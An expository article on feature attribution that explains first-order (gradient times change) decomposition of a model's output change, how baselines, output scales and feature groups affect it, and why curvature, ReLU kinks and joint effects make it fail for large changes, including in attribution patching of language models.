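# Linear and non-linear decomposition of output change across input features, and why the linear kind fails for large changes

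## What it means to divide an output change among input features

A machine-learning model takes in many numbers and returns one, such as the probability that a photograph shows a fireboat, an insurance premium, or the difference between a language model's scores for two possible next words. When several inputs change at once, the output changes by a single amount. Feature attribution methods divide that amount among the inputs, or features. The linear method multiplies each feature's change by how steeply the output responds to that feature at the starting point. This takes little compute and is usually accurate for small changes. For large changes, it can miss most of the output change or even get its direction wrong, so researchers have proposed several non-linear replacements.

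Dividing an output change among input features requires two inputs. The start point, x′, is the input to compare against, which most of the literature calls the baseline or reference. The end point, x, is the input whose output needs explaining. For a model f, the output change is f(x) − f(x′). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this difference as the quantity that most additive methods are designed to divide.

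The start point is a choice, and it affects the share each feature gets. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify using one by pointing to how people assign blame, which is by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. They suggest an all-black picture for image models and an embedding of zeros for text models (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model). Other common choices are the average of the data, a random training example or a blurred copy of the image. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained a network on 2,000 artificial cases in which the outcome was X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, with X₂ averaging 2. In a typical case, the correct share for X₂ is about 2 when measured from zero, but near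 zero when measured from the average of the data.

### The case where the division is obvious

Suppose a taxi fare is 3 per kilometre plus 0.5 per minute. A trip of 4 kilometres and 10 minutes costs 17, and a trip of 6 kilometres and 20 minutes costs 28. Distance accounts for 3 × 2 = 6 of the difference of 11, and time for 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is an uncontroversial division. For any linear function f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + c, when the input changes from x′ to x, the share of feature i is its coefficient times its change, wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), and the shares add up exactly to the change in output. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) calls attributions for linear models canonical for this reason.

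The coefficient is the price per kilometre, which is the same for every trip, whereas the share also depends on the number of kilometres. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) makes the same distinction, treating the coefficient as a global attribution and the coefficient times the feature's value as a local one.

For non-linear functions, there is no longer an agreed way to divide the change. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) point out in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* that a number can be written as a sum of n numbers in infinitely many ways, so choosing one requires a further criterion. The difficulty also arises outside neural networks. In *Explaining the "Why"*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example from business monitoring in which the success rate of an online service falls within a minute from 71.4% (50 of 70 requests)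 to 66.7% (100 of 150), even though the rate rises in both of the data centres that handle the requests. The overall rate fell because traffic at the centre with the lower rate jumped from 20 requests to 100. A ratio is not a linear function of its counts, so the effect of one more request depends on all the others.

### Slopes, shares and the remainder

The linear decomposition extends the taxi calculation to models without fixed coefficients by using slopes instead. The slope of f in feature i, or the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the change in output per unit of change in that feature, for a very small change with every other feature held fixed. The gradient is the list of all the slopes at one point. For a neural network, a single backward pass, the same calculation used in training, computes the whole gradient.

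The first-order decomposition pretends that the slopes keep their starting values all the way to the end point:

share of feature i = ∂f/∂xᵢ (at x′) × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

Geometrically, it replaces the surface of f by the flat plane that touches it at the start point. Whatever the plane misses is the remainder:

remainder = [f(x) − f(x′)] − sum of the shares

Published versions of the formula differ in where they take the slope. Deng and colleagues take it at the input under study, rather than at the baseline, and measure the change from there to the baseline. This choice affects the result for non-linear functions but not for linear ones, whose slopes are the same everywhere.

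Slopes alone do not divide an output change among the input features. In Koenen and Wright's example, the network's slope in X₂ was close to 1 in every test case, whether X₂ was large or small. The slope correctly measured the output's sensitivity to X₂, but it did not show how much X₂'s contribution differed from case to case.

A decomposition is complete if its shares add up exactly to the output change. Completeness is also called "local accuracy" or "summation-to-delta". Sundararajan and colleagues call it a sanity check and consider it clearly desirable when people use the model's score as a number, for example when a model sets insurance premiums from credit data. The first-order decomposition is complete only if the remainder is zero. Some methods do not aim at completeness. The method in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns scores for the internal parts of a language model and only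 compares them with one another, so adding the same constant to all of them changes only their sum. Such scores can rank the parts, but they do not divide an output change among them.

Completeness alone is also a weak requirement. If the output rose by 7 and two features changed, assigning 7 to one feature and 0 to the other is a complete division, and so is assigning them 100 and −93.

### A function small enough to work by hand

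The function f(a, b) = a²b equals 1 at the start point (1, 1) and 8 at the end point (2, 2), so the output change is 7.

The slope in a is 2ab, which equals 2 at the start point. The slope in b is a², which equals 1 there. Each feature increases by 1, so the first-order shares are 2 for a and 1 for b. These shares account for 3 of the total output change of 7, leaving 4, more than half, unassigned to either feature.

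The slopes are exact at (1, 1), but they change as the inputs move. By (2, 2), the slope in a has grown from 2 to 8 and the slope in b from 1 to 4. On a step one tenth as long, to (1.1, 1.1), the output would change by 0.331 and the remainder would be only 0.031. Two other methods give shares that add up to the full change of 7, though they divide it differently. Integrated gradients averages the slopes along the straight line between the two points. Shapley values average each feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be switched.

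### Three meanings of "linear"

The word "linear" has three meanings in this literature, and it is easy to take one for another.

In "linear decomposition", the word "linear" describes an approximation of the model by a flat plane. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), notes that of the methods it reviews, only the input gradient treats the whole model as linear in its input. For integrated gradients and SHAP, the best-known method built on Shapley values, it finds linearity only in the attributions: the output equals the value at the start point plus a sum of shares, which is true of every complete method. Yet about a page later it lists both methods under "Locally linear around x". In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) reject that description for Shapley values, which in their analysis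 do not depend on the neighbourhood of x and have no relation to the gradient there. They seem to be right, because computing a Shapley value means evaluating the model at mixtures of the start and end points, which can be far apart. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper behind SHAP, adds to the confusion by defining "additive feature attribution methods" as those whose explanation is a linear function of on/off variables. Both "additive" and "linear" describe the explanation there, and the model itself can have any shape.

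A different use of the word concerns additive functions. An additive function is a sum of one-feature functions, each of which may curve as much as it likes; statisticians call such a model, when they fit it to data, a generalized additive model. Koenen and Wright's X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ is one. What an additive function lacks is joint effects, parts of the output change that appear only when two or more features change together. (A joint effect, or interaction, is a fact about the model. Two inputs can be strongly correlated in the data without having any.)

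The function g(a, b) = a² + b rises from 2 to 6 over the same change in inputs, from (1, 1) to (2, 2). The term a² rises by 3 and the term b by 1, so the natural shares are 3 and 1. But the slopes of g at the start are 2 and 1, so the first-order shares are 2 and 1, with a remainder of 1. Curvature in one feature is enough to make the first-order decomposition inaccurate, even when the right division is obvious. The first-order shares for a²b were also 2 and 1, because the two functions have the same slopes at (1, 1). A method that uses only those slopes cannot distinguish g's rise of 4 from a²b's rise of 7.

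*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) calls an attribution method "linear" if a feature's share of the change in an additive function equals its share in its own term taken alone. If the method is also complete, the only feature in a term gets that term's entire change, so a must get the 3 from a² and b must get 1. All methods that are complete and linear in this sense therefore agree on additive functions, and any disagreement between them must come from joint effects.

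The remaining meaning is the linearity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its shares should be the same weighted sum of their shares. The axiom covers any pair of models, additive or not. For f + g, that is a²b + a² + b, the slopes at (1, 1) are 4 and 2, so the first-order shares are also 4 and 2. These are the sums of the shares for f (2 and 1) and g (2 and 1). The first-order decomposition always satisfies the axiom because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy it too, so a method praised for its "linearity" may still produce a non-linear decomposition.

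### From pixels to activations

Everything so far applies to any kind of feature. The features may be the pixels of an image, the columns of a table or the entries of a word's embedding. They may also be activations, the intermediate values a neural network computes on the way to its output, since the output is a function of those too. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that work on input features and work on internal components use much the same techniques, though they grew up in separate communities with separate vocabularies. For example, the first-order decomposition is called attribution patching when it is applied to activations.

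Attribution patching is a shortcut for activation patching, an experiment on a running model. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* illustrates activation patching with the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the small language model GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". In a second version, Mary gives the bag, so the correct completion is "John". The measured output is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two names. The experimenter runs the model on both versions and stores the activations, then runs the second version again, replacing one activation with its stored value from the first. The rest of the network computes its output using the replaced value. If the output moves back towards "Mary", that activation carried information about who gave the bag.

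In symbols, let h be the activation in the run that the experimenter interferes with, h + δ its value in the other run, and M the measured output as a function of this one activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, then write the two quantities as follows:

activation patching: M(h + δ) − M(h)

attribution patching: gradient of M at h, times δ

When the activation is a list of numbers, the product is computed by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The first line is the exact measured value, and the second is a first-order estimate of it.

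An estimate is worth accepting because it takes much less computation. Activation patching needs a new run of the model for every activation tested, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the language model Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them with two forward passes, one for each version of the prompt, and one backward pass.

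Nanda patches values from the intact prompt into the altered one. Kramár and colleagues do the reverse, then take absolute values because they want to rank components by importance, not divide the output change among them. The direction of patching can change the result even of the exact experiment. If a and b in a²b are two activations, switching a from 1 to 2 while b stays at 1 raises the output by 3, but switching a back while b stays at 2 lowers it by 6.

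Patching also changes what "error" refers to. Starting from (1, 1), activation patching gives 3 for a and 1 for b, while attribution patching gives 2 and 1. The estimate is therefore off by 1 for a and exact for b, for a total error of 1, although the remainder of the full decomposition was 4. The other 3 is the joint effect, which appears only when both values change. Activation patching changes one component at a time, so its results leave out the joint effect and add up to 4, not 7. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, call these effects "isolated" and warn that estimating them accurately does not guarantee an accurate account of what happens when several components change together.

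Adding up effects is also harder in a real network because activations in early layers feed those in later ones. An early component's effect may consist largely of its effect on a later component, so a sum over both would count that part twice. Nanda notes that attribution-patching estimates add up within one layer, so the estimate for a whole attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads (the units that carry information between positions in the text). The estimates for a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8 cannot be added in this way.

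## Setting the question and computing the first-order decomposition

The first-order decomposition is quick to compute, but it first requires choosing a start point, a scale on which to measure the output, a set of features, and a point at which to take the slopes. Each choice affects each feature's share of the change. Some also affect the size of the remainder, so choosing well can improve accuracy more than switching to a more elaborate method.

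### The start point

The start point can be artificial, such as a black image, or it can be another real input.

Artificial start points suit questions about a single input with no natural predecessor, such as why a network recognises a fireboat in a photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one with a score near zero, because complete shares then add up to roughly the score itself and readers can ignore the start point. A low score is not enough, because an attacker can make tiny changes to a photograph of a microscope so that it gets a chosen score for "elephant". Shares measured from that photograph would partly reflect the microscope, so the start point should also be free of signal. The all-zero embedding qualifies, even though it corresponds to no real word, because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero.

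With any fixed start point, a feature that has the same value at both points has zero change, so it gets no share even if its value matters. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a medical example. A patient with a blood sugar level of 0 would be dying, but if the start point is all zeros, blood sugar gets no share of the predicted risk. Similarly, if the start image is black, the pixels of a black camera get no share.

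The alternative start points for images also have drawbacks. The valid image farthest from the original has no pixels in common with it but still contains a lot of information about it. A blurred copy gives little weight to pixels that resemble their neighbours. Random noise can match the original at some pixels by chance, but averaging over many noise images corrects this. In a first-order decomposition with slopes taken at the end point, each share is a fixed slope times a change, so a single calculation from the average start point gives the same result as averaging the shares from every start point.

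Another option is to start from the model's average output over a whole population. For non-linear models, this is not the same as the output for the average input. If a is 0 half the time and 2 half the time, then a² is 1 at the average input but 2 on average. Averaging also requires choosing how to fill in the features that are not yet switched to their observed values. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) illustrate this with a model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂, in data where both are 0 or both are 1, equally often. Suppose both are 1, so that the output exceeds its average by 0.5. If x₁ is filled in only from cases that match the observed x₂, the Shapley value of x₂ is 0.25, half of the difference, even though the model never uses x₂. If x₁ is filled in from all cases, x₂ gets a share of 0, and they argue for this method.

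A real start point is better when the question is about an actual change, such as why a success rate has fallen since the previous minute, or about a contrast, such as the one between the two sentences about John and Mary. Liu, Zhang and Xie (2022) use a real start point in *Explaining GNN over Evolving Graphs using Information Flow*. They study graph neural networks, which classify each node of a graph using information from its neighbours, and ask why a node's predicted class changes when someone adds a link. Their start point is the graph before the addition, and they warn that shares measured from a different graph, such as an empty one, do not explain this change.

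Decomposing both outputs from the same artificial start point and subtracting can give credit to a feature that didn't change. For the worked function f(a, b) = a²b, when b rises from 1 to 2 and a stays at 1, the output rises from 1 to 2, and b should get all of the change. Measured from (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns two thirds of the output to a and one third to b, whatever their values. Subtracting therefore assigns 2/3 of the change to a and only 1/3 to b.

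A drawback of using a real input as the start point is that any feature the two inputs have in common gets a share of zero. In the John and Mary sentences, this includes the word "store", even if the model needs it to predict a name.

### The output scale

A classifier usually computes a raw score, the logit z, and then converts it to a probability p. With two classes, the conversion is the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Its curve is steepest at z = 0 and flattens as p approaches 0 or 1.

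Suppose the logit is x + 3y, and x and y both rise from 0 to 1. The logit rises from 0 to 4, and the probability from 0.500 to 0.982, a change of 0.482. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), which equals 0.25 at the start, so the first-order shares are 0.25 for x and 0.75 for y. They add up to 1.0, more than twice the true change, and imply a final probability of 1.5. On the logit scale, the shares are 1 and 3, which add up to the true change of 4. The error therefore comes entirely from the sigmoid, which converts the logit to a probability.

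Taking logarithms can also remove joint effects. Since log(a²b) = 2 log a + log b, the logarithm of the worked function is additive, so the two features no longer interact. But it is still curved in a and b. Its slopes at (1, 1) are 2 and 1, so the first-order shares are again 2 and 1, which sum to 3, while the true change is log 8, or about 2.08. The decomposition becomes exact only if the features are also changed to log a and log b, which gives shares of about 1.39 and 0.69. These are shares of the change in log f, and converting them into shares of the original change of 7 would require another rule.

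Models with more than two classes use the softmax function to convert their logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Raising all the logits by the same amount leaves every probability unchanged, so the logit of one class can rise while its probability stays the same or falls. One remedy is to decompose the difference between two logits, as in the John and Mary experiment.

Liu and colleagues warn against using different classes at the two points in this comparison. Suppose the probabilities of three classes go from 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The log-ratio of the old winner's probability before the change to the new winner's probability after it is zero, even though the predicted class has changed. The log-ratio of the first class to the third, computed at both points, falls from 0.51 to −0.51. A two-class comparison can still miss changes in other classes. If the probabilities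 go from 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the ratio of the first to the second stays at 2.

In their own solution, they first divide the change in every logit exactly into contributions, then search for the few contributions that best reproduce the change in all the probabilities together, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). In a later paper, *A Differential Geometric View and Explainability of GNN on Evolving Graphs*, Liu, Zhang and Xie (2024) keep these steps separate because the contributions add up in the logits but affect the probabilities nonlinearly.

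The argument for using probabilities anyway is that people act on them. A rise in the logit from 4 to 8 is as large as a rise from 0 to 4, but it raises the probability by only 0.018, a change that a doctor deciding whether to order a test would hardly notice. Logits are still usually the safer choice for a first-order decomposition, as long as the results also include the change in probability.

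### The features and their groups

A single input number is often too small a unit to be useful. A colour photograph of 100 × 100 pixels contains 30,000 such numbers, and a word's embedding may contain hundreds. Mucsányi and colleagues list larger units for images, including superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), whole objects, and concepts that no set of pixels can represent.

In a first-order decomposition, a group's share is the sum of its members' shares, but the exact effects of switching features do not add up this way. In the worked function, the exact effect is 3 for switching a alone, 1 for b alone, and 7 for both together, while the first-order estimate for the group is only 3. Larger groups therefore bring more joint effects into the exact effect that the estimate has to match.

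Shares must keep their signs when they are added. To draw a readable picture, programs often give each pixel a single number, either the sum of the absolute slopes for its three colour values or the largest of them. The resulting map can rank pixels, but it does not divide the output change among them. Keeping the signs does mean that large shares can cancel within a group. Liu and colleagues describe a logit change of 2 made up of shares of −9, 10 and 1. The two shares with the largest absolute values add up to 1, the same as the smallest share alone.

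We can also use groups to answer questions that we can't answer with single features. Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients on a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of the score, and all other pairs together for −3%. In the graph example, by contrast, the natural features are too coarse, because only one link changed and it would get the whole output change. Liu and colleagues therefore divide the change among the paths along which information travels through the network, since a single new link can create many paths.

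Changing a feature's unit of measurement affects its share only if the conversion is non-linear. Switching from kilometres to metres makes the slope a thousand times smaller and the change a thousand times larger, so the share stays the same. Switching from a to log a replaces an approximation that is linear in a with one that is linear in log a, so the shares change.

### Where to take the slopes

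If we take the slopes of the example function at the end point instead of the start point, its first-order shares rise from 2 and 1 to 8 and 4. Their sum rises from 3, which is 4 below the true output change of 7, to 12, which is 5 above it.

It is natural to compute the slopes at the start point when predicting what a change will do, and at the end point when explaining one particular prediction. Either way, the same slopes can be reused for many choices of the other point. Computing them at the end point, with an all-zero start point, gives the widely used method gradient × input.

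Neither choice is safer in general. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. It rises with slope 1 until x = 1 and is flat after that. When x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises by 1, but x gets a share of 2 if we use the slope at the start and 0 if we use the slope at the end. Image classifiers can behave similarly. When Sturmfels and colleagues moved gradually from a baseline image to a photograph, the score that the network Inception V4 gave to the correct class rose early and then levelled off, so we can learn little about that rise from the slopes at the photograph.

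Always taking the slopes from the start point also breaks a symmetry. Swapping the start and end points should change only the sign of each share, since the output then falls by as much as it rose before. Instead, the shares of a and b change from 2 and 1 to −8 and −4.

For the worked function, the choices combine as follows:

| Output | Features | Slopes taken at | Share of a | Share of b | Sum | True change |
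|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a²b | a, b | start | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| a²b | a, b | end | 8 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| a²b | log a, log b | start | 1.39 | 0.69 | 2.08 | 7 |
| log(a²b) | a, b | start | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.08 |
| log(a²b) | log a, log b | either | 1.39 | 0.69 | 2.08 | 2.08 |

In every row, a gets twice as much as b, so any row is enough to tell which feature matters more for this function and this change. But only the last row has the correct amounts.

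### The calculation and its cost

Once the choices are made, the calculation is short:

1. Run the model forward at the point chosen for the slopes, keeping the intermediate values.
2. Run one backward pass from the output, which gives the slope in every feature.
3. Multiply each slope by the change in its feature, and add up the products within each group.
4. Run the model forward at the other point to get the true output change, and subtract the sum of the shares to find the remainder.

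The last step is optional, but it takes only one more forward pass, and without it nobody can tell how much of the change the shares leave out.

The backward pass takes little compute because all the features share its intermediate results. To compute a²b, a program might compute u = a² and then f = u × b. At (1, 1), both u and f equal 1. The program then works backwards from f, whose slope in u is b = 1 and whose slope in b is u = 1. The slope of u in a is 2a = 2, so the slope of f in a is 1 × 2 = 2. In a deep network, thousands of inputs feed the same later layers, and the program computes the output's slopes in those layers only once.

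Without a backward pass, we could change one pixel slightly, measure how much the score for "cat" changes, say from 96.5% to 96.4%, and repeat this for every pixel. As Mucsányi and colleagues note, that takes one forward pass per pixel plus one for the original image, or 10,001 passes for a 100 × 100 pixel image. One backward pass replaces the 10,000 passes for the changed images, but it handles only one output number at a time, so decomposing the logits of ten classes separately takes ten backward passes.

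### When the result is exact or nearly so

Besides linear functions, the first-order decomposition is exact for some changes in networks that are far from linear overall.

In a network built only from linear layers and ReLU units, each ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, returning 0. A linear region is a set of inputs that all produce the same pattern of on and off units. Within a region, the network is a chain of linear steps, so its output is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* gives the weights as the product of the network's weight matrices after setting the entries for the off units to zero.

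A network with two ReLU units is enough to see this:

g(x, y) = 2·ReLU(x + y − 1) − ReLU(y − x)

At (2, 1), the first unit is on and the second is off, so g = 4 and both slopes are 2. The same unit is on at (3, 2). The first-order shares for this change are 2 and 2, and the output rises by exactly 4. If the end point is (3, 5) instead, the shares are 2 × 1 = 2 and 2 × 4 = 8, which add up to 10, but the output rises by only 8, from 4 to 12. The shares are wrong because y becomes larger than x along the way and switches on the second unit, which the slopes at (2, 1) don't account for.

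Two forward passes can check for this by showing which units are on at each point. If the patterns match, the straight line between the points stays within the region, and the shares are exact. If they differ, the shares may still be close, since a unit that has only just switched on contributes little.

The guarantee does not extend to networks with smooth nonlinear functions. If the only such function is a sigmoid or softmax at the end, one can decompose the logits instead. Language models are harder because their attention layers multiply activations together and apply a softmax in the middle of the network. Researchers can make parts of these models linear by holding some of these values fixed. A decision tree's output is constant within each region and jumps at the boundaries, so every slope is zero and the first-order decomposition assigns zero to every feature.

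For smooth functions, the result is nearly exact when the slopes hardly change between the two points. In the worked function, the remainder is about 1% of the output change when both inputs rise by 0.01, 9% when they rise by 0.1, and 57% when they rise by 1. How small the change must be depends on the curvature. In the earlier logit example, raising the logit from 0 to 0.4 changes the probability by 0.0987, and the first-order prediction of 0.1 is off by just over 1%.

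### A bound on how far other methods can depart from it

The first-order decomposition is only an approximation, but it is part of the result of many other methods. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove this in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* for every method that is complete, assigns zero attribution to features the model ignores, and satisfies the linearity axiom.

The proof starts by splitting the model into a constant, a flat plane that touches it at some point x₀, and a leftover function R. By the linearity axiom, the model's shares are the sum of the shares for these pieces. The constant depends on no feature, so its shares are zero. The plane is an additive function, so each feature gets the change in its own term. This gives

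shares of f = slopes at x₀ × changes in the features + shares of R

For the worked function with x₀ at the start, the slopes contribute 2 and 1, and R rises from 0 to 4. Of this 4, 1 comes from the curvature of a² and must go to a, so the methods can differ only in how they divide the remaining 3. The choice of x₀ is arbitrary, however. With x₀ at the end, the slopes contribute 8 and 4, and R accounts for −5. The equation alone therefore does not show that the first-order shares are a good approximation, because that depends on the size of R.

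To limit that term, Taimeskhanov and Garreau make three further assumptions. Every input lies between 0 and 1, as pixel values usually do. The model is twice differentiable, so it has a Hessian, the table of second derivatives that says how the slopes change as the inputs move. And the method must be stable: if the outputs of two models never differ by more than ε, their lists of shares may differ by at most L × ε, for some constant L. The length of the list of shares of R, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares, is then at most

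L × d × M / 2

where d is the number of features and M is the largest size the Hessian reaches anywhere in the allowed range. If the model is linear, M is zero and all these methods coincide with the first-order decomposition.

The bound can be very loose. M is a maximum over all possible inputs, including ones far from the two being compared. The factor d is the largest possible squared distance between two inputs. For a colour image of 100 × 100 pixels, d is 30,000 even if the start and end points differ in only one pixel. The true remainder shrinks rapidly as the points move closer together, but M and d stay the same. Taylor's formula for the remainder depends only on the curvature between the two points. The constant L depends on the method and the input, and the theorem does not specify its size.

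Shapley values meet the stability assumption, because each one is an average of differences between two outputs, so an error of ε in the outputs can move it by at most 2ε. Integrated gradients does not meet it in general. Adding the ripple 0.001 × sin(1,000,000 × (a − b)) to a model changes no output by more than 0.001. But along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where a equals b, the ripple adds 1,000 to the slope in a and subtracts 1,000 from the slope in b, and the shares change by the same amounts. A bound for integrated gradients has to come instead from the limit on slopes, which cannot differ from their starting values by more than M times the distance travelled. With x₀ at the start point, this limits the length of the last term to M√d/2.

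ReLU networks have no Hessian at the points where a unit switches. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose to extend the theorem to them by smoothing the network slightly and then reducing the smoothing to zero. But the slope at a smoothed corner has to change entirely within a narrow strip. As the strip narrows, the second derivative there grows without limit, and so do M and the bound. For such a network, comparing the on/off patterns at the two points is therefore more informative than the theorem.

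## Why the first-order decomposition fails for large changes

The first-order decomposition applies the slopes at one point to the whole change, so it is wrong to the extent that the slopes differ elsewhere. A short derivation gives an exact formula for the remainder. The formula covers smooth curves, sharp kinks and joint effects, even though these produce quite different errors.

### The remainder along a straight line

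Suppose the inputs move in a straight line from the start point to the end point, and let φ(t) be the model's output a fraction t of the way. The true output change is φ(1) − φ(0). The first-order shares add up to φ′(0), the output's rate of change at the start. If the output kept changing at this rate, the shares would add up to the true change.

In general the rate varies. If it rises by some amount at point t, the output gains that amount over the rest of the line, which has length 1 − t. Writing φ″(t) for the speed at which the rate itself changes, and adding up the gains, gives

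remainder = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) φ″(t) dt

Curvature near the start gets the most weight in the remainder because it affects the slope over more of the path. In the example a²b, going from (1, 1) to (2, 2), both inputs equal 1 + t along the line, so φ(t) = (1 + t)³ and φ″(t) = 6(1 + t). The integral of 6(1 − t)(1 + t) from 0 to 1 is 4, which matches the remainder found earlier by subtraction.

The formula also limits how large the remainder can be. Let C be the largest curvature anywhere on the line, that is, the fastest that a slope changes per unit of distance. Then φ″ never exceeds C times the squared length of the change, and the weights 1 − t integrate to one half, so

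size of remainder ≤ C × (length of change)² / 2

In the worked example, C is about 6.5 and the squared length is 2, so the bound is about 6.5, while the true remainder is 4.

Doubling every feature's change doubles the first-order shares but quadruples this bound. The table shows what happens to the worked function when a and b both start at 1 and rise by the same amount.

| Rise in a and in b | Predicted output change | True output change | Part of the true change missed |
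|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0300 | 0.0303 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.331 | 9% |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 57% |
| 2 | 6 | 26 | 77% |

A change counts as large here if the slopes vary appreciably somewhere along the line between the original and changed inputs. For a sharply curved function, this can happen within a hundredth of a unit.

For attribution patching, Zhang and Wang split the error into a term that depends on the Hessian at the start of the path and a remainder that grows with the cube of the path's length. Their bound on the remainder requires the Hessian's rate of change along the path to be bounded. They argue that the usual parts of a language model meet this condition, including softmax, smooth variants of ReLU, and normalisation layers whose input is not constant. When they estimated the rate from three points on each path, the resulting bound held in 82% of the cases tested in GPT-2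 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. A true bound would always hold, so in the remaining cases the Hessian must have changed faster than estimated somewhere between the three points.

The bound contains the squared length because the slopes are taken at one end of the line. With slopes from the midpoint, the errors of the two halves largely cancel. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that for a smooth model only a third-order error remains. For a²b, the slopes at (1.5, 1.5) give shares of 4.5 and 2.25, which add up to 6.75, while the true change is 7. Midpoint slopes work less well when the slopes change abruptly.

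### Curvature in a single feature

In the worked function, the first-order shares are too small but have the right sign. Curvature can also reverse the sign, even in a function with no joint effects. Take

h(a, b) = 2a − a² + b

and let the inputs go from (0, 0) to (3, 1). The slopes at the start are 2 and 1, so the first-order shares are 6 for a and 1 for b, and the predicted output change is 7. In fact, the output falls by 2. Since h is additive, each feature gets the change in its own terms, which is −3 for a and 1 for b.

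The slope in a is 2 − 2a, which falls from 2 at a = 0 to zero at a = 1 and −4 at a = 3. The contribution of a therefore rises to 1 at a = 1, returns to 0 at a = 2 and then turns negative, while its first-order share keeps growing in proportion to a. A medicine that helps in small doses and harms in large ones has an effect of this shape. Anyone who used the first-order shares to decide which input to raise to increase the output would choose a, but raising a from 0 to more than 2 would reduce the output.

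With the slopes at the end point, the share of feature a is −12, which has the right sign but is four times the correct size. The midpoint slope of −1 gives the correct share, −3, because the curvature of h is constant.

### Kinks and flat stretches

A network built from linear layers and ReLU units has no curvature inside a linear region. Its slopes change only at kinks, where a unit switches on or off. The integral for the remainder then becomes a sum with one term per kink:

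remainder = sum of (jump in slope at the kink × distance left to the end point)

The earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is a simple example. When x goes from 0 to 2, the slope drops by 1 at x = 1, and x still has a distance of 1 to go, so the remainder is −1 × 1 = −1. This equals the true change of 1 minus the first-order share of 2.

The same rule explains the error in the earlier two-unit network, g(x, y) = 2·ReLU(x + y − 1) − ReLU(y − x). Between (2, 1) and (3, 5), its first-order shares added up to 10, but the output rose by only 8. Along the line, y − x equals −1 + 3t, so the second unit switches on at t = 1/3. The output's rate of change is 3 lower over the remaining two thirds of the line, so the output ends 3 × 2/3 = 2 below the first-order total.

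A function that is flat at both ends is harder to deal with. The function ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2) is 0 up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2 and stays there. When x goes from 0 to 3, the output changes by 1, but the slope is 0 at both endpoints, so the first-order share is 0 whichever endpoint is used. The slope at the midpoint is 1, which gives a share of 3 instead of 1.

Image classifiers can saturate along most of the line from a black image to a photograph. In one example from Walker, Jha and colleagues' *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023), the logit of the class under study rose from 0 to 7.2 in the first fifth of the path. They call the stretch where the logit changes rapidly the decision region, and they found that slopes there gave much clearer maps of the important pixels than slopes from the flat part. In one case, the slopes 2% of the way along the path were enough to produce a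 map they considered excellent. These judgements were made partly by eye, but there is a reason to expect the difference. Where the output is flat along the line, the first-order shares must add up to zero, but the map can still contain large positive and negative values that cancel. These values describe how the output would respond to small changes in the finished photograph, after the logit has already risen.

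### Features that act together

Joint effects cause errors even when the output is a straight line in each feature taken alone. The simplest case is the product ab. When a and b both go from 0 to 1, the output also goes from 0 to 1. The slope for each feature equals the other feature's value, so both slopes are 0 at the start and both first-order shares are 0. If the slopes are taken at the end instead, both are 1 and the shares add up to 2. When a changes by Δa and b by Δb, the shares based on the starting slopes leave out exactly Δa × Δb.

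The Hessian separates this kind of error from curvature in single features. Its diagonal entries describe how each feature's slope changes as that feature moves, and its off-diagonal entries describe how the slope changes as another feature moves. For a²b at (1, 1), the diagonal entries contribute 1 to the remainder of 4 and the off-diagonal entries contribute 2. The last 1 comes from the joint effect growing as a increases.

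With n features there are n diagonal entries and n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A colour image of 100 × 100 pixels contains 30,000 numbers, which gives about 450 million pairs. Most may have almost no effect, but many tiny joint effects with the same sign can still add up to a substantial remainder.

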